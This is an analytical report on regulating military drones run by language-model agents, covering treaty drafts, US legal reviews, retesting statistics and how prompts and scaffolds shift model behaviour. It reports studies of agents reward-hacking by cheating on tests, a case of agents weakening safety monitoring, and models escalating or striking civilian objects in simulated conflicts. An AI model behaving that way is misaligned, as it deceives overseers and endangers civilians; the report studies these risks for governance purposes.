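Even if Anthropic had won the argument, it would have had trouble enforcing its terms. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can in principle read the system prompt, the tool descriptions and every request the model makes. But the infantry company's model runs on a computer in the command vehicle, so its supplier would see none of this unless the army shared its logs.

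Complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs might not be enough either. A tool described as "send coordinates to unit 7" could direct a camera drone or a loitering munition. The permission code is outside the model, so the model can produce the same request whether an officer must approve it or the program carries it out immediately. The supplier would need to inspect the scaffold, which the customer wrote, to tell these configurations apart.

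The public knows even less about how forces use these models. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that American forces used Claude in the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January. They also report speculation that, in the campaign against Iran, Claude was involved in a missile attack on a school that killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker put much more blame on the Maven targeting software and the officials behind it than on Claude. In Baker's account, outdated information led Maven to target the school, which had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016.

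If Baker is right, a contract banning fully autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the attack. The ban would restrict who or what selects a target, but the reported failure was in the data, and people could have made the final decision using the same wrong information.

A supplier could train its model to refuse some requests, but the model has only the information the scaffold gives it. If the prompt falsely states that an officer has approved every target, the model may have no way to verify the claim. NSPM-11 also bars vendors from materially changing a fielded system without government approval, so the supplier would need that approval to replace the model with a stricter one.

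The supplier could still complain, sue or end the contract, but only after it discovered the breach. A contract could give the supplier the right to inspect scaffolds and logs, but the department has little reason to agree when a competitor will supply a model without requiring inspections.

### The treaty drafts and modified weapons

A treaty would bind its member governments no matter which company's model they used. Human Rights Watch has urged governments to negotiate one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an agreement with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons. It argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to distinguish civilians from combatants, partly because they cannot understand subtle signs of what a person intends. It also warns of bias in the algorithms, and argues that opaque, unpredictable systems make it hard to hold operators or developers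 accountable.

Better models could weaken the argument about recognising civilians, but the argument about accountability is more durable, and editable software strengthens it. After an unlawful attack, investigators might find that a developer had replaced the model, a contractor had added a tool and a soldier had rewritten the prompt, each without knowing what the others had done.

An expert group under the convention worked from 2024 to 2026 on possible elements of an agreement. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Together, the infantry company's drones and the model in its command vehicle fit this description. The description is clearer than the American definition,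 which leaves officials to work out where the weapon system ends.

Under the draft, states should also review a modification to an existing autonomous weapon if the change has "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. This test depends on what an edit does, so it avoids the American dispute about whether a prompt is an algorithm. The instruction to treat uncertain vehicles as hostile would need a review if it significantly changed which vehicles the drones attacked.

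But the clause applies to weapons that are already autonomous, and the move from C to E makes a non-autonomous weapon autonomous. A separate clause calls for legal reviews when states develop or adopt autonomous weapons, which should cover that move if officials notice it. Both clauses use the word "should", and both call for a legal check, not approval by senior officials. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) records that campaigners asked in March 2026 for the whole section to become binding.

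Under another clause, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. In the company's scaffold, this would forbid the model from using notes in its memory to widen its search area, but would not stop a soldier from typing in a wider one.

### What changed in September

At the group's final session, which opened on 31 August, governments argued over how large a modification must be to require a review. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Mexico shared Belgium's concerns about the word "substantial". Britain preferred "material impact" because legal reviewers are more familiar with that standard. Ukraine opposed merging the clause on modifications with the one on new weapons and called it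 "an important safeguard against misuse of technologies".

The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, used "material" throughout the next draft. According to a later United Nations transcript, he explained that terms such as "substantially" had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity". Directive 3000.09 uses "substantially" to determine when a modified weapon needs a new senior review. "Material" may be easier for lawyers to use, but it still doesn't specify how many more wrong vehicles the drones would have to attack before a change counted as material.

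The same redraft dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and stockpiling unlawful autonomous weapons, because some delegations would not accept the word "shall". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch credits the report with affirming the need for human control and judgment, but blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening it. Among other changes, the final version no longer refers to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

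It is unclear whether the modification clause survived. Human Rights Watch did not list it among the losses, which is weak evidence that it survived, but Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Losing traceability would matter for prompt edits even if the clause survived. Britain's delegate had described traceability as the ability to reconstruct the history, data and decision logic behind an AI system's output. Without it, a government that reviewed a modified weapon might be unable to tell later which prompt was running when the weapon attacked the wrong target.

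### The November decision

The convention's member states met in November to decide what to do with the report. A majority thought existing law was inadequate for automated targeting, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. But the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia prevented formal treaty negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology.

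On 21 November the states gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide whether it will be binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called the decision a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

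After more than ten years of talks, governments now have a mandate to write an agreement. But no new treaty limit applies to the infantry company's drones, and a finished treaty would bind the United States only if it joined.

The Red Cross has proposed much firmer limits. In a working paper for the August session, ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". It would restrict the rest to military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks, rather than a house that soldiers happen to occupy. The words "or used" are important for a general-purpose model, which may not have been designed to attack people. If a soldier changed the target in F from "any tank" to "any enemy soldier", the weapon would fall under the ban as soon as it was used that way.

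### Whether fixed limits can work

A statute can make an edit illegal and let courts or commanders punish the person responsible, but someone still has to detect the edit. If Congress banned configuration F tomorrow, the company could still create it with one edit.

Supporters can reply that a fixed limit is easier to check. An inspector has to determine whether a configuration attacks people without an operator selecting them, which is simpler than judging whether the weapon differs substantially from the approved one. The inspector doesn't need to know the weapon's history or the scope of its approval, and officials cannot waive the limit to meet a deadline.

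However, simple limits miss many harmful changes. The prompt to treat uncertain vehicles as hostile stays within the Red Cross's limits on intended targets, even if the drones then destroy more farm lorries. A broader rule against edits that make attacks less accurate would prohibit it, but officials would have to test each edit and judge the result. Fixed limits are therefore most useful for banning a few configurations that Congress or a treaty would never allow, and most prompt edits would still need another kind of review.

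The objection about rivals is harder to answer for a treaty than for the Senate's proposals. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to verify a prompt, because a soldier can replace it as soon as they leave. If only one side obeyed a ban on F, its drones might become useless whenever jamming cut off the operator, while the other side's drones kept attacking.

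Some of the law of war already works without such inspections. Armies forbid attacks on civilians even when an enemy commits them, and they enforce the rule through training, investigation and punishment. Requirements for records and a working stop function could work the same way, and would give little advantage to an enemy that ignored them. A ban on selecting targets without an operator could be a much greater disadvantage in battle, so its supporters need a stronger argument for it than for record-keeping.

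## How much prompts and tools change behaviour, and what retesting can show

Most prompt edits would need a test even with fixed legal limits. How much testing they need depends on how well results from one configuration predict the behaviour of the next. A few checks may be enough if edits rarely change behaviour much, but testers have to start again after every edit if a new prompt or tool invalidates all earlier results.

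No public study has measured how much prompts and tools change the behaviour of an armed system. The evidence comes from office and programming tasks, safety questions, conflict games and unarmed robots, and almost all of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

### The same model in different agent programs

A change in how the agent program handles memory can turn a middling score into a nearly perfect one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two programs on turn-based games whose rules and goals the model must discover by playing. In the standard program, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other program uses OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard program and 98.6 percent in the other. At the low setting, the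 scores were 17.5 and 98.0 percent.

The reasoning setting also had odd effects. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 35.2 percent in the standard program, twice its score at the low setting. An engineer who changed this setting on the infantry company's drones to get faster answers might not even guess whether performance would improve or worsen.

On everyday work the differences are usually smaller. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven agent programs, often called harnesses, on 274 general tasks such as cleaning up sales data. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best program than in their worst, on a 100-point scale. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in one program and 25.9 in another. Stronger models tended to vary less. The study ran each combination only once, so chance may explain part of the smaller gaps, but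 it could hardly explain a gap of 39 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on a programming benchmark in a standardised program and 55.4 percent in Claude Code.

Other comparisons suggest that the choice of model matters much more than the choice of program. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a test in which five programs running one model were 4.9 points apart, while twelve models in one program were 16.8 points apart. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a statistical comparison across many benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of program effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks and found the same ranking in all three program settings. The programs differed mainly in how stable the results were from run to run, which matters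 more for a drone than for a research assistant because a drone doesn't get repeated attempts at an attack.

These results are evidence against the idea that any change to a scaffold voids earlier tests. But they are mostly averages over well-made scaffolds built for similar work, and a unit with one model and one mission needs to know how its own combination performs. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found, across 6,204 scored runs, that the best scaffold for Claude, GPT and two other model families changed from one benchmark to another.

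Averages can also hide opposite effects on safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then in three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored evaluations. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

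On the sycophancy questions, the same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. This happened because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question, so the copies answered a different kind of question. Gringras also found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could change a score by about 5 to 20 points, so part of the change may come from the measurement rather than the model's behaviour. Gringras concluded that each configuration needs its own safety test.

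### Prompts in simulated conflicts

In the studies closest to military use, models lead simulated countries. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had eight copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, each lead a country through a simulated 14-day crisis. Every day the copies chose from 27 kinds of action, each scored from −2 for peace talks and similar steps to 60 for nuclear escalation.

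With the ordinary prompt, the average escalation score was 6.37. Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, asking the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before it acted. The average fell by 57 percent, to 2.76. An instruction to balance objectives against risk cut the score by 28 percent, while a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1 to almost 0 reduced escalation by 48 percent.

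Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, because fixes as simple as adding a sentence to the prompt work. But if someone later deletes that sentence, the fix is lost and the earlier test results no longer describe the system. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times on one small model without much safety training, so larger models may react less to prompt changes.

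A deadline may have a similar effect. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 won none of its games against other models when there was no deadline but 75 percent of those with one, which works out at six of eight. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game but a third of those with deadlines. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended scenarios but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat.

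The crises also differed in other ways, and each model played only a few games, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Still, a commander is likely to add a deadline to an order. "Destroy the tanks before 0600" has the same targets as "destroy the tanks", and few people would consider it a new configuration.

Replacing the model can change the choice of targets even if the prompt stays the same. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compared off-the-shelf models as agents in a simulated conflict. All of them attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent across models. These models had not gone through military testing, so the rates are weak evidence about a finished weapon, but the fourfold difference suggests that a targeting test of one model is poor evidence about its replacement.

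### New tools and new models on robots

Robots provide the best evidence on tools, because the model has to find a real or simulated object and move towards it. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested several models connected to robots in different ways. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen and succeeded in 6 percent of attempts with camera images alone. Success rose to 32 percent when the model also had a cursor, a small red X that it could move over the image to learn which object was there and how far away it was.

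A finding that the model can't do something may no longer hold once someone adds a tool. In the infantry company's case, a tester might conclude that the model cannot guide a drone to a moving vehicle, but a range-finding tool added later could enable it to do so.

Other aids made little difference, and some helped one model and hurt another. When Berman and colleagues replaced a robot dog's forward view with a view from a camera behind it, Mythos Preview's navigation score rose by 10.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 3.6. On a real robot dog, they drew a crosshair on the camera image to help Opus 4.6 steer. The crosshair helped in a hallway, but in another run the model concluded that a small trash can was safely to the left of it, walked into the can and dragged it for a couple of metres.

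Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows that an overall score can hide large differences between tasks. In this November test, models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, with ten new scenes for each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but together they put only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 episodes. Flying a drone to a visible vehicle is probably more like the walking task than the dishwasher task, so a poor overall score would be weak evidence that a model could not do it.

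Before the scored episodes, each model had five practice runs per task and kept the notes and code it wrote. The scores therefore apply to the model together with those files. If a weapon's scaffold also keeps notes, testers would have to freeze those notes for the results to stay valid.

New model versions can also quickly make a test out of date. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reported on trials in which the robotics company XDOF had models operate a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, repeating each 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent. Greater ability can make a weapon capable of something that testers had ruled out.

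### Rules that agents stop following

An agent may obey a rule in tests and break it once it sees other agents break it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass it. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

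Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared file of their teammates' earlier work. When the file showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The model's parameters and the rule stayed the same.

One sentence in the instructions was enough to start agents cheating. When single agents read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated, but those agents worked in teams, so the sentence was not the only difference between the groups. The sentence only described how the grading worked and did not lift the ban on cheating. In October 2026 OpenAI described something similar outside a laboratory, when its own agents took routine instructions as permission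 to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Rejecting the cheat helped only somewhat. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Behaviour also depended on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The infantry company's drones could share a file like this if the scaffold logged every attack and marked it as approved. One entry recording an attack on a lorry that didn't match the target description might then serve as a precedent. Nobody knows whether it would, because Vaid tested only programming, planted the first cheat in most experiments and gave the agents a task they could not complete honestly. Testers could not find out by running the drones one at a time.

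### From benchmarks to weapons

The percentages in these studies don't transfer to armed drones. A weapon's scaffold would probably have fewer tools than a programming agent's, and a separate image-recognition program might identify the vehicles, which would limit how much a prompt could alter. But none of these experiments included an enemy who jams radios and sets out decoys. The studies do show that prompts, tools and memory, which the drones would also depend on, can have large effects that are hard to predict.

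Some test results remain valid after a prompt edit. The edit doesn't affect tests of the drone's battery, radio or warhead. It also doesn't affect a test showing that the permission code blocks every weapon release until the operator picks a target, as long as none of the model's tools can edit that code. Results that depend on the model's output, such as how often it mistakes a lorry for a tank, become doubtful. They still give testers reason to expect a similar result after the edit, but they don't prove it.

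### The person who is supposed to be watching

Tests of a supervised weapon also have to include the supervisor, whose performance depends on how much the agent does alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an international scientific assessment that found people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails.

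More approval requests don't necessarily solve this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies of approval fatigue, in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. If the model asked for consent at each of twenty steps in attacking a target, twelve drones would send the operator 240 requests for a single round of attacks.

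If the system asks the operator only at the end, the operator sees a proposed target without having followed the search, and loses what researchers call situation awareness, an understanding of what is going on around the system. Mitchell and colleagues write that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors. Experienced programmers, for instance, have assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan.

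Operators' skills also fade as machines do more of the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because it leaves operators less prepared to take over when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training, rotating supervisors and adding deliberate pauses to the software.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers and office workers. Soldiers with a narrow task and regular drills may stay alert for longer. The paper also doesn't estimate how many more errors a supervisor misses as an agent takes on more steps, so testers can't use it to correct their results. A trial with a rested operator who knows that evaluators are watching shows how configuration E's ten-second veto works under good conditions, but not how the same person performs in the sixth hour, after 200 correct proposals in a row.

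### How many trials one configuration needs

Suppose the company wants to show that configuration F attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements. This figure is an assumption, because the directive calls for an acceptable level of failure but doesn't specify a number.

If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through one trial without a failure would be 0.999. The chance of getting through *n* independent trials would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95% confidence, testers need enough trials to make such a lucky streak no more than 5% likely:

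0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure. If they decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 4,740. At twenty live trials a day, 2,995 trials would take five months.

A weapon that only just meets the standard will usually fail this test. Even if F's true rate were 1 in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, the chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure would be only about 22%.

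By the same formula, a short perfect record proves little. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten episodes of some tasks in the humanoid test, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 answered honestly 84 times out of 84, which rules out only a cheating rate above about 3.5%, with 95% confidence.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run F 3,000 times in the same ten desert scenes, they learn much more about those scenes than about desert conditions in general. At a temperature near 0, the model may give almost the same answer each time a scene is repeated, so repeats add very little information. Trials also stop being independent if the scaffold's memory carries notes from one to the next.

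It also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the trials resemble real operations. An enemy who discovers that a certain decoy works will use it again, so the rate in battle could rise even if the software stays the same. Finally, testers have to recognise every failure and agree on what counts as a trial. If a trial is one look at one vehicle, and the drones examine 500 vehicles an hour, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means one mistake every two hours on average.

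### Testing 51,200 configurations

Now suppose the company can choose among ten prompts, eight tools that can each be on or off, five autonomy settings and four models. Eight on-off choices give 2⁸, or 256, sets of tools. The number of configurations is:

10 × 256 × 5 × 4 = 51,200

If each configuration needs its own 2,995 trials, the total is about 153 million trials. One more prompt would add 5,120 configurations and about 15 million trials, and one more model would add 38 million trials.

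Even this doesn't give 95% confidence in all the configurations at once. Each test has a 5% chance of passing a configuration whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. If all 51,200 were that bad, around 2,560 would pass by chance. To be 95% confident that none of them passes, testers would need roughly 13,800 trials for each configuration, or about 700 million in total.

The example's total is a worst case because it treats every combination as possible and equally uncertain. Some combinations would make no sense, such as a prompt for attacking vehicles without any tool that finds them, and limits on what a unit may configure would remove many more. But the example also allows for only ten fixed prompts, while an operator who can type freely could enter any number. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions in advance, because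 developers build agents to be flexible.

### What grouping, simulation and regression tests can save

Testers can cut the total sharply if they are willing to assume that some differences don't matter.

| Approach | Configurations tested | Trials without failure | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each configuration alone | 51,200 | About 153 million | A claim about each configuration separately |
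| Keep five minor tools always on | 1,600 | About 4.8 million | The same, if turning those tools off makes no difference |
| Cover every pair of choices at least once | 50 | About 150,000 | A claim about those 50 only |
| Pick a configuration at random for each trial | Up to 2,995 | 2,995 | A claim about the average across all 51,200 |

Grouping works well when there is a physical or logical reason for it. For example, a tool that reports the drone's battery level probably doesn't affect which vehicles the model attacks. But the crosshair looked like a minor aid until the robot dog hit the trash can, and a formatting step that few people would have chosen to test caused the damage in Gringras's scaffold.

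Covering pairs means choosing configurations so that every prompt runs at least once with every model, every model with every autonomy setting, and so on. Fifty well-chosen configurations are enough. They would find a prompt that fails with one particular model, which the results on sycophancy suggest is a real danger, but they can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined. For example, there are 200 combinations of prompt, autonomy setting and model, and 50 configurations leave at least 150 of them untested.

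Testing a random mix of configurations takes the least testing but hides the most failures. Up to 51 configurations could attack the wrong object every time while the average failure rate stayed below 1 in 1,000. If the company happened to prefer one of those configurations, the average would not reveal the problem.

Simulation saves time but doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. If a simulated engagement takes a minute, a thousand computers could run all 153 million trials in about 106 days, compared with about 21,000 years at twenty live trials a day. This helps only if the simulator includes whatever causes the failures. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while the models worked out their next motor commands, because real-time control of a legged robot would need about 83 commands a second and the models managed fewer than one. They wanted to measure ability without the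 delay, but a weapons tester who did the same would miss every failure caused by reacting too late.

The real robot also encountered situations that a simulator's designer might not think to include. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target, a table, reflected in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until someone stopped it. A drone could make a similar mistake with a tank's reflection in a shop window. Live trials therefore help testers count failures and find conditions missing from the simulator, which they can then add.

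Regression tests repeat old tests after a change, which suits the directive's requirement to retest modified weapons. They can catch a serious fault overnight but are bad at detecting a small deterioration. Suppose testers keep 500 varied scenes that F has passed and rerun them after every edit. If an edit raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one failure in the rerun is more than 99%. If the rate only doubles, to 2 in 1,000, the chance is about 63%. An unchanged weapon would also fail at least once in 39% of reruns, assuming its output varies from run to run, so one failure is weak evidence that the edit did harm.

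Old test scenes also cover only what somebody thought to test before. Suppose the scenes for configuration D, in which the drones attack one approved formation, contain only that formation and a few civilian cars. If an edit turns D into F, in which the drones may attack any tank in the valley, the drones will still pass every old scene because none includes another tank. Testers need new scenes that target the edit.

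A regression test loses value once the people or programs writing the fixes can see it. In Vaid's experiments with teams of AI agents, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. If a contractor uses AI agents to write the decoy fix and lets them read the 500 scenes, the agents could produce code that recognises those scenes instead of the decoys. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, so the contractor would have to hide some of the scenes from both its programmers and their agents.

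## Which changes should require a new approval

Tests can show whether an edit has made a weapon worse, but an edit that passes every test may still need a lawyer's opinion or the signatures of three senior officials before troops may use the weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, a modified autonomous weapon goes back to the officials only if it "substantially" differs from the approved one, but the directive has no measure of what counts as substantial. Regulators of medical devices and civilian AI face much the same problem, as do lawyers who review weapons, and some of their rules are more precise.

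### When a modified weapon needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires governments to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out these reviews.

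The treaty doesn't define "new". In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counted an existing weapon as new if it is modified in a way that alters its function. It also counted any weapon modified after passing a review, and set no minimum size for the modification. Read literally, that would include a weapon that had only been repainted.

In a March paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) used a narrower test. It says governments must carry out a new review if an autonomous weapon's functioning changes in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets, whatever the cause, and gives machine learning as an example. If the scaffold on the infantry company's drones stored notes from earlier attacks and the model began to choose different vehicles as a result, the drones would need a new review even though nobody had edited anything.

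But almost any edit to the prompt affects target selection a little, and the ICRC doesn't specify how large the effect must be.

Buchan argues that only a "material change" makes an existing weapon new. Making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel would not be material, but allowing software that defends a country's computer networks to pursue attackers into their own networks would be. On this view, lawyers don't have to review AI weapons continuously throughout their lives, though some governments and scholars have suggested they should. Australia's 2024 guide extends legal review of autonomous weapons to their time in service, and Britain has said that any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review.

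Buchan is probably right that lawyers can't keep re-examining a weapon whose prompt changes every day. But somebody has to monitor the weapon continuously, or nobody will notice when small changes in its memory add up to a material one. Buchan also argues that a weapon needs a new review if the law changes. If the United States joined a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, configuration F, in which the model attacks any vehicle of a given type, would need another legal review even if nobody had edited it.

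### American legal reviews

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. The Department of Defense calls for legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so even configuration C, in which the operator picks each target, needs these reviews.

A separate directive, 2311.01, requires a legal review for every new or modified weapon, according to *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute article by Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough. Under the Army's own regulation, if soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid and a central office must write a new one.

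It is unclear whether moving from C to E, in which the drones attack unless the operator vetoes within ten seconds, would meet the Army's threshold. The drones still attack enemy vehicles with the same warhead, so a contractor could argue that the use and effects are the same. The ICRC's test is better here because it directly covers target selection.

A test based only on effects would suit the drones badly. The Air Force's 2018 instruction on legal reviews, *AFI51-401*, defines a minor modification to a cyber tool as one that is needed to deploy, use, control or recover the tool and doesn't change its intended effects. If the Army applied that definition to drones, someone could call removing the operator's approval a minor modification, on the grounds that it changes how the drone is controlled but not its intended effects.

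American reviews also focus on questions that a prompt rarely affects. According to McKee and Colclough, the lawyers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. Telling F's model to treat unclear vehicles as hostile probably wouldn't change the answers. A careful reviewer might still object, because lawyers also look at the proposed concept of employment and can recommend restrictions. But the Air Force instruction doesn't require the review to cover legal problems with how a unit employs a weapon, and a programme office could easily treat a prompt as a matter of employment.

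The lawyers may not see the software, because definitions of a weapon system differ. The Air Force quotes a broad definition from the department's military dictionary, as it stood in 2016. It includes the weapon and all the related equipment, services and personnel it needs to work by itself, which would cover the model in the command vehicle. Buchan quotes an older Army definition that includes only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which would leave the model out. Directive 3000.09 relies on the dictionary, so the broad definition is the better guide to what officials should review, and it would make sense for the lawyers to use it too.

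A commander may be breaking the law even if no rule required a new review. In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon without being able to understand and predict its effects well enough violates the ban on indiscriminate attacks. If a soldier rewrites the prompt for F and sends out the drones without testing the change, the commander may not be able to predict what they will attack. This gives the army a legal reason to retest after edits that seem too small for a lawyer to review.

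### Legal reviews near the front

McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and the other side's sensors no longer recognised them. The obvious response is a software update, perhaps within hours. If every substantial update had to wait for an opinion from the Army's central legal office, that office would become a "single point of failure".

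They suggest that unit lawyers could write the initial reviews, that theatre commands could take over some categories, or that a new board could handle urgent cases first. In one version, the central office would review a base system and lawyers in the theatre would review modifications to it. They also want a stricter definition of a substantial modification. They ask when retraining an approved weapon on new enemy tactics should require a review, but don't answer the question.

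Michael Meier, who teaches law at Georgetown University, makes a similar case in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025). Soldiers in Ukraine modify drones themselves, and Meier thinks a central review of everything they build would be unrealistic. He would have military lawyers closer to the front do the reviews, with help from the central reviewers to keep the results consistent. He thinks the reviewer should consider a new review after a significant change, but he doesn't think every change needs one.

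A lawyer in the field may know the enemy's decoys better than anyone in Washington, but will probably know less about the model. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field will always have the technical knowledge to review AI, or access to people who do. Even a good test record may be hard to interpret. If nobody can explain how a model tells civilians from combatants, Buchan writes, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". A field lawyer could reasonably approve a change that central reviewers have already described and set tests for. Asking the same lawyer to decide overnight whether to approve a new way of choosing targets would be much riskier.

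### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets companies get approval in advance for changes to AI in medical devices. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device. The agency first issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and published a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

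*FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) summarises the three parts of a plan: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. If a later change follows the plan, the company can release it without a new marketing application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application, and the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help companies decide.

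The senior officials could attach a similar plan to their approval of F. Suppose they approved it for attacks on one type of tank in open desert:

- **Planned change:** the contractor may update the model or prompt to recognise new decoys, but the type of tank and the terrain must stay the same.
- **Protocol:** each version must run through several thousand scenes that the contractor hasn't seen, and may misidentify at most 0.5 percentage points more vehicles than the approved version.
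- **Impact assessment:** a decoy filter that looks for engine heat may make the drones ignore parked tanks, or attack a warm lorry, so the scenes must include both.

With this plan, the contractor could release a decoy fix as soon as it passed. The directive already allows officials to define the scope of an approval. The plan would add a test for whether a particular update falls within that scope.

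Changes to weapons are harder to plan in advance than changes to medical devices. An enemy who learns how the drones recognise decoys will make different ones, whereas a tumour doesn't change to fool a scanner. The officials would have to describe the planned change broadly enough to cover decoys nobody has seen yet, which makes its impact harder to assess. The maker of a medical device also normally controls its updates, but a soldier can type a new prompt in the command vehicle.

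Companies have been slow to use these plans. In a research letter, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI-enabled devices didn't have one between 2023 and 2025, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA's final guidance only appeared near the end of that period, so this is weak evidence against the idea. But a plan takes work and foresight, and weapons contractors may also decide it is easier to apply again later.

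### "Substantial modification" in the EU's AI Act

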